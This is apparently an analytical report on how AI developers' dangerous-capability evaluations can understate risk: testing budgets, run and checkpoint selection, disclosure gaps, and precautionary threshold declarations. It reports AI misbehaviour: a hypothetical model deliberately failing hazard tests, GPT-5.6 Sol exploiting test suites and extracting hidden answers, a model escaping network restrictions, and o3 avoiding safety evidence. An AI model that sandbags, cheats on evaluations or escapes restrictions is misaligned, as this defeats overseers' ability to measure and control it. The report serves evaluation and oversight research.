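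As an example of how this could affect safety decisions, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. None of the measurements cover biological weapons. Scores on medical questions stayed flat as the budget grew, which suggests that a larger budget might matter less for biological weapons, at least on question-and-answer tests, but the evidence is limited.

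Readers need to know the testing budget to interpret a score in a system card. In March 2026 AISI wrote that some organisations disclosed their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, but that the practice was "not yet consistent". In the 2025 reports that the Future of Life Institute compared, Anthropic and OpenAI named tools and numbers of attempts for several tests, while Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither. Critics complained at the time that companies rarely explained why their results implied safety.

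### When low effort is sandbagging

A weak test result counts as developer sandbagging only if it meets three conditions. It must come from an evaluation, not everyday use. The model must score well below what the best available elicitation would have brought out. And the underperformance must be strategic, meaning that the developer causes it because it believes a low score will benefit the company. Because this last condition depends on what the developer believes, it includes a company that weakens a test to escape a duty that turns out not to apply, and excludes one that doesn't realise a low score would help it.

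If the model itself adopts the strategy, the developer may be deceived too. For example, a company might train a model to care about profit, and the model might learn from its training documents that high hazard scores are expensive and fail the tests on purpose. The company would benefit without having planned the result or knowing about it. Redwood suggests looking for such behaviour in irregular results, such as a model that fails easy tasks while passing harder ones, or a score that departs from the trend across earlier models. Sandbagging by the developer might leave no such trace, because a company that puts the same modest effort into testing every model lowers all their scores and the trend stays smooth.

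Limiting a test to save money also produces low scores, but a developer with that motive would set the same limit if no obligation depended on the result. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks cyber time horizons, although its research shows that this understates what they can do. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI keeps the limit so that results remain comparable, and because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, AISI found that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks. AISI uses this limit even though it would not have to pay for safeguards if a model scored high, so a low token limit alone is weak evidence of a bad motive. Low scores can also come from errors that nobody chose, such as a bug in the test software.

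A team might spend months improving its test software and stop while the score is still comfortably below the threshold. This kind of work, called elicitation, generally raises the score. More of it can change the decision only by triggering the duties, which already apply once the score is above the threshold. Any team that stops below the threshold therefore stops at a point that suits its employer, whatever the team's motives.

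The size of the remaining gap helps show whether the second condition, underperformance, is met. If the threshold is 60 points, a team at 30 that gained one point in its last month of work has good reason to stop. A team at 50 that gained eight points in its last month doesn't, because two more months at that rate would take it past the threshold.

Whether the team at 50 stopped for strategic reasons depends on what it would have done if a high score had been welcome. The team has sandbagged if its manager said that eight more points would be awkward, but not if it chose the stopping date before seeing any scores, though it may have chosen badly. Perhaps most likely, nobody made a decision. The score caused no alarm, other work was waiting, and the engineers moved on. Strictly, that fails the third condition, since nobody intended the low score. The obligation still shaped the result, because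 the same team might have kept going if it had been trying to win a coding benchmark.

Outsiders can sometimes make that comparison, which is easier than finding evidence of what a team was thinking. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google disclosed that for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, its software made several attempts and used the model's own judgement to choose among them. The same model had no such help when it got its original RE-Bench score. This difference doesn't establish a pattern, because Google reported most of its other advertised scores from single attempts, and Google itself corrected the RE-Bench score.

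### Choosing not to look

A developer can also avoid a high score by not running the test. Behavioural economists call it strategic ignorance when people avoid information because it would create a duty or make a preferred choice harder to justify. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which one person divides money with another. When participants could stay uncertain about how their choice affected the other person, they used the uncertainty as an excuse to be selfish while still appearing fair.

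Tafveez then tested whether AI models behave similarly. Four models had to decide whether to examine safety evidence before launching a product, with 100 points for a successful launch. All four always looked when looking was free and created no duties. Charging 60 points to look reduced the rate to 18% for OpenAI's o3 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.8. When looking was free but could lead to mandatory repairs and a possible delay or cancellation, o3 looked 40% of the time. When repairs were still required but cancellation was no longer possible, it looked 86% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 always looked in both cases.

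These results are about models and are weak evidence about companies. However, they show that the threat of losing the project deterred o3 much more than the duty to fix a problem did. Safety frameworks combine the two, so a developer whose model crosses a threshold usually faces both.

Strategic ignorance falls outside the definition of sandbagging, since a model can't underperform on an evaluation that nobody ran. It is also hard to distinguish from skipping tests to save resources. Anthropic didn't run its hardest cyber tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the model had solved only 4 of 13 medium ones. That seems reasonable, although success rates don't always drop sharply as tasks get harder. On one of Google's cyber tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 46% of medium challenges (13 of 28) and 33% of hard ones (4 of 12).

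Google acknowledged that it had no dedicated evaluation for one of its AI research thresholds, which concerned a substantial acceleration of AI progress. It used RE-Bench to argue that the model was too weak to reach that threshold. A test may be missing because nobody has worked out how to build it, but a framework that treats a missing result as a pass gives developers a reason not to build one. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out, which reduces the benefit of not knowing as long as the company is honest about its doubts.

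### How much effort is enough

The best defence of limited effort is that no developer could try everything, so a critic can always name something it left out. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate. In its example of a model going from 5% to 30%, each doubling would add about 5 points, so the next 5 would require 100 million tokens and the 5 after that 200 million. Better prompts and scaffolds will also keep appearing after the model is released.

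Cost is a weaker defence for limited testing when the tests are automated. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its cyber suite would cost about $3,500 per model, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Longer tasks cost more, and AISI estimates that a task that would take a person a week requires billions of tokens. Skilled staff and trials with human participants are also more expensive. For its trial on planning to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic gave each participant 12 hours and had outside specialists grade the plans, which it could hardly repeat for every new prompt or scaffold.

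If a test requires 200 attempts, custom software and a team of machine-learning engineers, a high score may also be weak evidence of what a lone novice could do. Safeguards triggered by such a score would burden legitimate users to prevent a danger that few people could create. This argument is sound for thresholds that concern novices, but much weaker for those that concern states or the developer's own use of the model, since states and developers have engineers and computing power to spare.

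These arguments favour a standard based on what attackers could elicit. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call the absolute ceiling of a model's capability "an increasingly elusive target". They report that developers are increasingly asking what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. Redwood describes a similar approach, in which a test team plays the role of the attackers and must be at least as capable as them. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably be both larger and more skilled than the group of lone terrorists likely to try.

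With a standard like this, testers know when they can stop. Outsiders can also check whether the standard was met, because money, staff and time are easier to measure than good faith. An early version of Anthropic's policy used a simpler rule, which covered techniques costing less than 1% of the model's total training cost. That rule is easy to audit, but it bases the required effort on the developer's spending rather than on what an attacker could afford.

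The weakness is that the developer usually decides how skilled an attacker to assume. A company that assumes a clumsy one can justify a weak test without hiding anything. Even an honest choice involves judgement. In Anthropic's trial, the threshold was a group average of 80%. With the model's help, participants from outside the company averaged 50% and employees averaged 57%, but one employee scored 91%. If many people try to misuse a model, the most successful may matter more than the average.

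Attackers' resources also change. A scaffold may take experts months to build, but anyone can copy it once they publish it. The price of tokens also keeps falling. Some attackers have assets that a developer can't reproduce, such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues concede that even with an adaptive standard, a developer may be unable to anticipate everything others could elicit.

AISI is working on a complementary rule that it calls a minimum informative budget. The tester raises the budget until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks. The stopping point then depends on the shape of the curve of score against budget rather than on assumptions about the attacker. If the curve keeps rising past any budget an attacker could have, the tester would still need an attacker-based limit. For the many cases in between, a developer could publish the whole curve and mark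 the budget it considers realistic. Readers who think the attacker has a larger budget could then read off the score at that budget.

Test results go out of date, whatever limit a developer chooses. Redwood recommends repeating the tests as methods improve, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer can add safeguards in response. If the developer has published the model's weights, repeating the tests may reveal a new capability, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

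## Choosing tasks, model versions and results to report

A developer that has tested a model thoroughly still has to decide which results to use. It may have run the same test five times, on three checkpoints, and some attempts may have crashed or relied on a trick. The developer chooses which tasks count, which checkpoint to test, how to score ambiguous runs and which results to publish. Each choice can move the model across a threshold, at least as outsiders see it, without changing what it can do.

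### Which run counts

Suppose a model's true score on a hazard test is 52, the threshold is 50 and the test's standard error is 3 points. As with the earlier model that was two points above its threshold, a single run has about a one-in-four chance (0.2525) of falling below the line. Now suppose the developer runs the test five times and the errors are independent. The lowest run stays at or above 50 only if all five do, so the chance that it falls below is

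1 − (1 − 0.2525)⁵ ≈ 0.77

The highest of the five runs falls below 50 only if all five do, which has a probability of 0.2525⁵, or about 0.001. The table also includes two other rules and a second model whose true score is 48.

| Result that counts | Model at 52 lands below the line | Model at 48 lands above the line |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 25% | 25% |
| Lowest of five | 77% | 0.1% |
| Median of five | 11% | 11% |
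| Average of five | 7% | 7% |
| Highest of five | 0.1% | 77% |

In this case, a developer that counts its lowest run avoids the obligation about three times in four, and one that counts its highest almost never does. Counting the highest run is the cautious choice, but it would also require safeguards from most developers whose models truly score 48. Using the average results in fewer mistakes overall.

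A developer could defend any of these rules if it chose one before testing. If it announced that the lowest run would count, critics could at least object that the rule was lenient. The choice is harder to defend if the developer first sees scores of 49, 51, 52, 53 and 56, which average 52.2, and then finds something wrong with every run except the one that scored 49.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that are the same in every run. If badly worded questions take 3 points off every run, the model at 52 will average about 49 however often the developer repeats the test. Averaging 25 runs instead of using one then raises the chance of wrongly scoring below the line from 63% to 95%, and makes the wrong result look more certain.

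The same problem arises when a developer combines different tasks into one verdict. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model must design DNA fragments that assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. A model reaches the company's lower level of concern only if it meets all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success on each pathogen with a given method, it would succeed on all ten only 35% of the time. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 met the criteria for one pathogen, so a lower threshold might not have made much difference.

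### Which tasks count

Suppose a model averages 52 on ten hazard tests, with a score of 79 on one of them. If the developer drops that test, the average falls to 49, which is below a threshold of 50.

Developers often have a good reason to drop the test on which their models score highest. Once models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes strong models from stronger ones. Retiring a saturated test is normal practice, but if the test measures a hazard, retiring it also removes the most alarming score from the evidence.

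A different problem arises when a company reports a test result without saying that it previously judged the test inadequate. In early 2025, in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of questions on laboratory biology, was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out dangerous capability. In the Claude 4 card that May, it reported that its new models scored below the test's threshold and didn't mention its earlier judgment. The result made little difference to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under the stricter ASL-3 protections anyway. It may have mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, which the company released without them because it judged the model to be below the thresholds of concern. Anthropic might have had a reason to trust the test again, but people who read only the Claude 4 card wouldn't have known that one was needed.

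Later in 2025, the Future of Life Institute still found a LAB-Bench subset among the biology tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The subset is no longer among the automated tests for known biological weapons in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model with two sets of safeguards, the looser of which is for vetted customers. Anthropic also intends to retire the DNA screening test because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

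Anthropic has gone further with AI research. Recent models beat the best human results on many of its automated research tasks, so it didn't run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model, along with a general capability index and internal measures of research speed. This is a reasonable response to tests that cover only short, well-defined problems, since a model can do well on them and still be a poor researcher. But outsiders can compare scores between models and repeat some of the tests, which they can't do with staff impressions.

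Changing a test's format can affect scores as much as changing the test. OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures, and had the model pick one correct answer per question. In this format, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have been too close to saturation to show the improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

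An update meant to leave a test unchanged can still change how models rank on it. When Anthropic revised its software for the VCT to suit newer models, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and all four scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.221. But if the threshold had been 0.57, the update would have moved Opus 5 below it and Mythos 5 above it.

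### Which checkpoint the developer tests

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its system card puzzled readers because o1 had done worse on several tests than o1-preview, the version it was replacing. Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. According to Roon, the company had run its preparedness tests, which inform its risk classifications, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon said the released model was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

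Another user asked why OpenAI hadn't tested the current version and revised the card. The answer was that fast progress meant the company had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous, not to showcase its abilities. The first reason is understandable, but the second is a reason to test the released model or a stronger one, because a weaker checkpoint's failure doesn't show that its successor would fail too.

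The mismatch probably didn't hide a threshold crossing. OpenAI had classified o1 as medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cyber attack and autonomy. Mowshowitz thought that more areas might deserve a medium rating but would have been surprised by a high one. There is also no evidence that OpenAI chose the checkpoint for its low scores. Mowshowitz asked the company which parts of the card described the released model and had no substantive answer two days later. OpenAI may have run further tests that it didn't publish. Earlier that year, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had described testing throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch".

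More recent cards are clearer on this point. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of eight developers records that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran their final biological safety tests on the released version of their models. It has no such entry for Google DeepMind or Meta.

Anthropic writes in the summary of its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 that it ran all the evaluations in the section on catastrophic risks on the final checkpoint. But a few pages later it explains that several scores for known biological weapons came from an earlier helpful-only version. The experts who probed the model by hand also generally used an earlier helpful-only version.

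Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, largely because those experts found that it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. The company suspects that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the version the experts used than in the final one. It says this difference modestly reduces its confidence, though it readily saw similar weaknesses in the final model. Testing either version alone could understate the model's abilities, since the final one may refuse tasks it could do and the helpful-only one may be a worse scientist. Testing both and counting the stronger result on each task would be more cautious, but slower.

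An earlier checkpoint can also be more capable than the released model. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's November 2026 release, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one. A low score from the early version would be better evidence that the release was below a threshold than a low score from a weaker version.

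### How to score a run in which the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, defined here as the length of software task the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

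| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, of which 5 succeed honestly, 5 fail honestly and 10 involve cheating. Its success rate is 25% if the tester counts the cheating attempts as failures, 50% if the tester discards them and 75% if the tester counts them as successes. If a model cheats mainly on long tasks, its time horizon depends heavily on this choice, because those tasks determine where its success rate falls to half.

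Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour estimate is almost seven working weeks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, but still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

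Counting cheats as failures makes sense when testing whether a model does honest work. It can understate ability, though, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Anthropic found some evidence of this when it corrected the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it found 11 problems that a group of cooperating agents had answered in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked answers and reran the problems, and the agents got 8 of the 11 right. The group's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, Anthropic found three such answers and marked them wrong. If it had done the same with all 11 of the group's answers, the group's score would have dropped to about 85.9%.

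These differences are small and BrowseComp isn't a hazard test, but both treatments appear in the same list of corrections, which shows how easily a developer can apply different rules to similar cases without intending to skew the results. Re-running the flagged attempts is probably the better method where the tester can remove the loophole. In a cyber test, counting a run as a failure because the model broke out of the test environment could hide its ability, since breaking out takes some of the skill the test is meant to measure.

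### What system cards leave out

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard some of them had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts separately judged whether the report met each criterion, then settled disagreements with a third. The team also sent its assessments to the companies for comment.

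Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, but no report met any of the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. The reports also varied widely in what they included. OpenAI's reporting at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and Google's met 5 of 19 for its own.

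Some of the omissions changed how a result looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. A reader of Google's chart would have seen that the new model was better than the old ones, but not that it was already performing like a specialist. (On one test, the experts had faced a harder version of the questions.)

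The comparison covers only three reports, all published before the standard existed, and leaves out trials with human participants. Reed and colleagues picked companies that already disclosed more than most, and they accept that others could score some criteria differently. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

Developers have reasons to withhold some of this. A sample question about a pathogen might help an attacker, and questions that appear online can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. Details of elicitation may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues think developers can deal with most of these concerns by publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, and by showing the full elicitation method to an outside body that confirms it was sound. These concerns don't explain why a company wouldn't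 say what result would have changed its mind.

Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon runs to 217 pages, yet Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also complains that Google switched between older models for comparison so that the new one always came out ahead. His clearest example concerns flattery of users, where Google has the usual reasons to want a good result. On a hazard test, a developer could likewise choose a comparison that makes a model look less dangerous.

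Outside testers may also need permission to publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. If a company used such a right, the public would see only the evaluations it had allowed.

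### Results that would count as a crossing

The Mythos 5.1 card comes closer to stating such results than the 2025 reports did. Anthropic gives a benchmark of "notable" capability for each automated biology test.

| Test | Benchmark | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a pathogen (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
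| Evading DNA screening | All ten pathogens with at least one method | One pathogen |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Above 75% of 57 human participants; a second benchmark is the best participant | Exceeded the first |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model used naively | Exceeded |

The top three rows concern known weapons. Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to help with those and applies the matching safeguards, so a high score there has little consequence for the company. The RNA and virus-shell tests concern novel weapons, where crossing the threshold would matter more. Mythos 5.1 exceeded a benchmark on both tests, and Anthropic still judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

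That judgement is defensible, since the company describes these skills as necessary but not sufficient for designing a new weapon. It gave more weight to experts' ratings of the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. A 4 would presumably have counted as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but it isn't clear how many 4s would have been enough.

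Mowshowitz raises the same problem with the November card for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work participants did with the model on one exercise would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. He agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold for novel weapons, but asks for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

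Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more specific. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which the company judges by looking for a sustained doubling in pace. Readers know in advance what would count, but they can't check whether it has happened, because Anthropic has removed many of its internal measures from the public version of its risk report as too sensitive.

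Other decisions rest on comparisons between models. Anthropic (2026) concluded in June that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the AI research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This reasoning is sound if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold and the tests cover the right skills, and it saves work on a model that doesn't advance the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes a weaker comparison for novel weapons. The model differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. But Mythos 5.1 had itself shown modest gains over Mythos 5. Modest gains can add up to a large one, so a developer that relies on such comparisons needs to regularly check its models against a fixed standard. The list of weaknesses partly serves as one, although Anthropic would still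 have to judge when a weakness had gone.

OpenAI fixes performance levels in advance but keeps them internal, as Reed and colleagues note. The overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the Critical cyber threshold in words and gives no number. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this threshold, so the missing number didn't help the company avoid the obligation. If it had decided otherwise, outsiders would have had little to compare the decision with.

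### Telling selection from good judgement

Two developers could each drop a hazard test on which their model scored 79 and correctly explain that the answer key contains errors. The first checks every answer key and would have dropped the test even if the model had scored 20, while the second looked for errors only because 79 was alarming. Their system cards could still be identical, because the developers differ in how they would have handled a lower score.

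If ten unrelated decisions by a developer all lowered a model's score, an outsider would have reason to suspect the developer of aiming for a low score, but not proof. Retiring saturated tests removes high scores whatever the developer's motive, and so does discarding runs in which the model found the answers online. An honest developer could therefore easily make choices that mostly lower the score.

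A plan written before the tests supplies the missing information. It would specify the tasks, the checkpoint, the number of runs and how to combine them, how to treat crashes and cheating, and what result would count as a crossing. If the plan includes a check of all answer keys, dropping the faulty test is no longer suspicious. If it doesn't, the developer can still drop the test, but should publish the result with and without it.

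METR did this in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its standard rule kept it from choosing whichever of the three estimates suited it, but a fixed rule doesn't ensure that a measurement is accurate. METR published the other two estimates as well because the rule clearly hadn't worked well for this model. Anthropic similarly reported two new ways of scoring its RNA test that distinguished better between recent models, but continued to apply its benchmarks to the original scores.

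A plan written before the final test could still be designed around the expected result. Anthropic tests several checkpoints during training, which helps it notice dangerous abilities early but also gives it a fair idea of the final score. To be useful, the plan would have to predate those earlier tests too, and outsiders would need some way to confirm its date.

A plan can also be too lenient. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of employees and said what answers would keep the model below its AI research threshold. Most respondents had to think that the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job, and most had to think that it made them less than three times as productive. Even if a quarter of them had believed that the model could replace a junior researcher, the outcome would have been the same. Critics could point this out because Anthropic had published the rule.

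Reed and colleagues propose that, before testing, a developer publish an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than it expects. They don't ask for a binding commitment, because they recognise that the science is young and that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. The developer could change its interpretation later, but it would have to explain the change to readers who knew what it had originally said.

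## Whether frontier developers avoid crossing their own thresholds

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several times that an AI model had crossed one of their own thresholds, more than once without firm evidence that it had. This conflicts with the cost model, which predicts that a developer will hold down a hazard score when the obligation is expensive and outsiders can't easily check the result. Frontier developers seem to meet both conditions, so such announcements should be rare.

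### Crossings that developers declared

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 under its ASL-3 protections, which aim to stop people from stealing the model's weights or finding a general trick for bypassing its refusals. The company hadn't established that the model had passed the threshold for biological weapons, but could no longer rule it out. According to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic saw no major new risk in the model but was "sufficiently rattled" to add protections anyway. That spring, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyber attack, which Google sets below the threshold itself.

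OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber security, again as a precaution.

Astra placed a heavier burden on OpenAI. On August 7, 2026, within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical, OpenAI announced the finding and paused the Astra workloads that didn't meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of these workloads were still waiting, and that raising security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical before it began releasing the model in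 September. If OpenAI had been determined to stay below its thresholds, it would probably have found a reason to keep testing.

The other pauses of 2026 are weaker evidence about scores. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks that summer while it made its research systems more secure. On September 20 a model in training got past its network restrictions, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and InfoCom reports that this decision was independent of any security incident.

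These decisions show that both companies will sometimes accept delay. But OpenAI's stoppages mostly followed failures to contain its models, and a developer can take such failures seriously while putting little effort into a biology test.

### Whether the safeguards were ready

A declaration is cheap if the developer already has the safeguards that it triggers. In most of these cases, the developer did.

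| Declaration | State of the safeguards | Delay announced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | In place at release | None |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | In place at release, after preparations that OpenAI described in June | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Released alongside a pilot access scheme for vetted cyber users | None |
| Astra, August 2026 ("cannot rule out") | Incomplete | Internal work paused, some of it for more than 11 days |
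| Astra, September 2026 (formal designation) | Ready enough for a limited release | None beyond the August pauses |

Only the August announcement clearly came before the safeguards did. Developers usually start building safeguards before they have a test result, which makes this pattern less suspicious than it would be if they waited for one. OpenAI's 2025 framework commits it to begin work once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. Google wrote in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that it had accelerated its mitigation work and that a revision might reach the cyber threshold within months. An honest developer that plans ahead will therefore often declare a crossing just as its safeguards become ready, as will a dishonest one that delays the decisive test until then.

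Later declarations in the same area take even less work. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and to add few new ones for most releases. After it had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, treating another model the same way meant extending protections it already had.

The difference in cost affects how much an observer can learn. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a company reports honestly and that it avoids expensive crossings. An honest company declares a given crossing 90% of the time. If the safeguards are ready, an avoider has little to lose and might declare it 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a declaration then raises the probability that the company is honest from 50% to

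0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

If the safeguards aren't ready and the avoider would declare only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 75%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the August announcement about Astra deserves more weight than the release of Opus 4.

But that announcement came only weeks after the breach of Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI could expect outsiders to look closely at any model that was good at hacking. If someone had later discovered that the company had missed or hidden a crossing, the damage would have been severe. An avoider in that position might have declared a crossing 60% of the time, which lowers the result from 75% to 60%.

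### A high rating can help sell the model

OpenAI didn't treat its first High cyber rating as bad news. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced the rating on Twitter. At the same time, the company launched a scheme for trusted users and offered credits for using its models. The trade site presented the rating as a security achievement, calling it a "significant stride", but the rating meant that the model might remove obstacles to large-scale cyber attacks.

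A High rating can have commercial value. If it costs a developer $40 million in safeguards but brings in $50 million from security firms, the developer gains by crossing the threshold and might even be tempted to exaggerate the hazard. A precautionary declaration makes exaggeration easier, because the developer gets the publicity without proving that the model can do what the threshold describes.

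Restricting access can also suggest that a model is powerful. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June, and Dianne Penn, a senior product manager there, called the release "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic gave up some sales by limiting the public version, but it also told security teams that it had a stronger model.

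Advertising does not easily explain everything OpenAI did with Astra, since the company could have had the publicity without stopping internal research. It explains the biology declarations even less well, because hardly anyone buys a model for its ability to help novices with pathogens. But the biology declarations came with safeguards in place, while the Astra declaration came before Astra's safeguards were complete and concerned a dangerous skill that customers pay for. A declaration that was both burdensome and commercially worthless would be much better evidence of honesty, and neither company has clearly made one.

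### Changing the line or its consequences

A developer that writes its own framework can limit its obligations without lowering a model's score. It can move the threshold, drop the category or reduce what it must do when a model crosses the threshold. Both companies have made changes of this kind.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company reduce its requirements for models that cross a threshold if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival did, announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

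OpenAI argues that its safeguards achieve less once a similar model is available without them. If attackers can use a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards mainly inconvenience legitimate users. This argument is sound for misuse, where attackers can choose between models. It is weaker for a model that acts against its developer's intentions, because a rival's lack of safeguards doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer to run.

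The clause also ties the requirements to the least careful developer of comparable models. Suppose two companies with such clauses each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a third releases a comparable model that blocks 40%. Both could drop to 50% and still be more protective than the third. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether it did. OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should at least find out. Its announcements from August to November 2026 describe added requirements.

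The same revision removed some thresholds. OpenAI dropped persuasion, on which it had rated o1 medium risk, from its tracked categories because it decided that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and needed a response from society as a whole. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the physical barriers are high. But it also gave AI self-improvement its own category, which created a new threshold.

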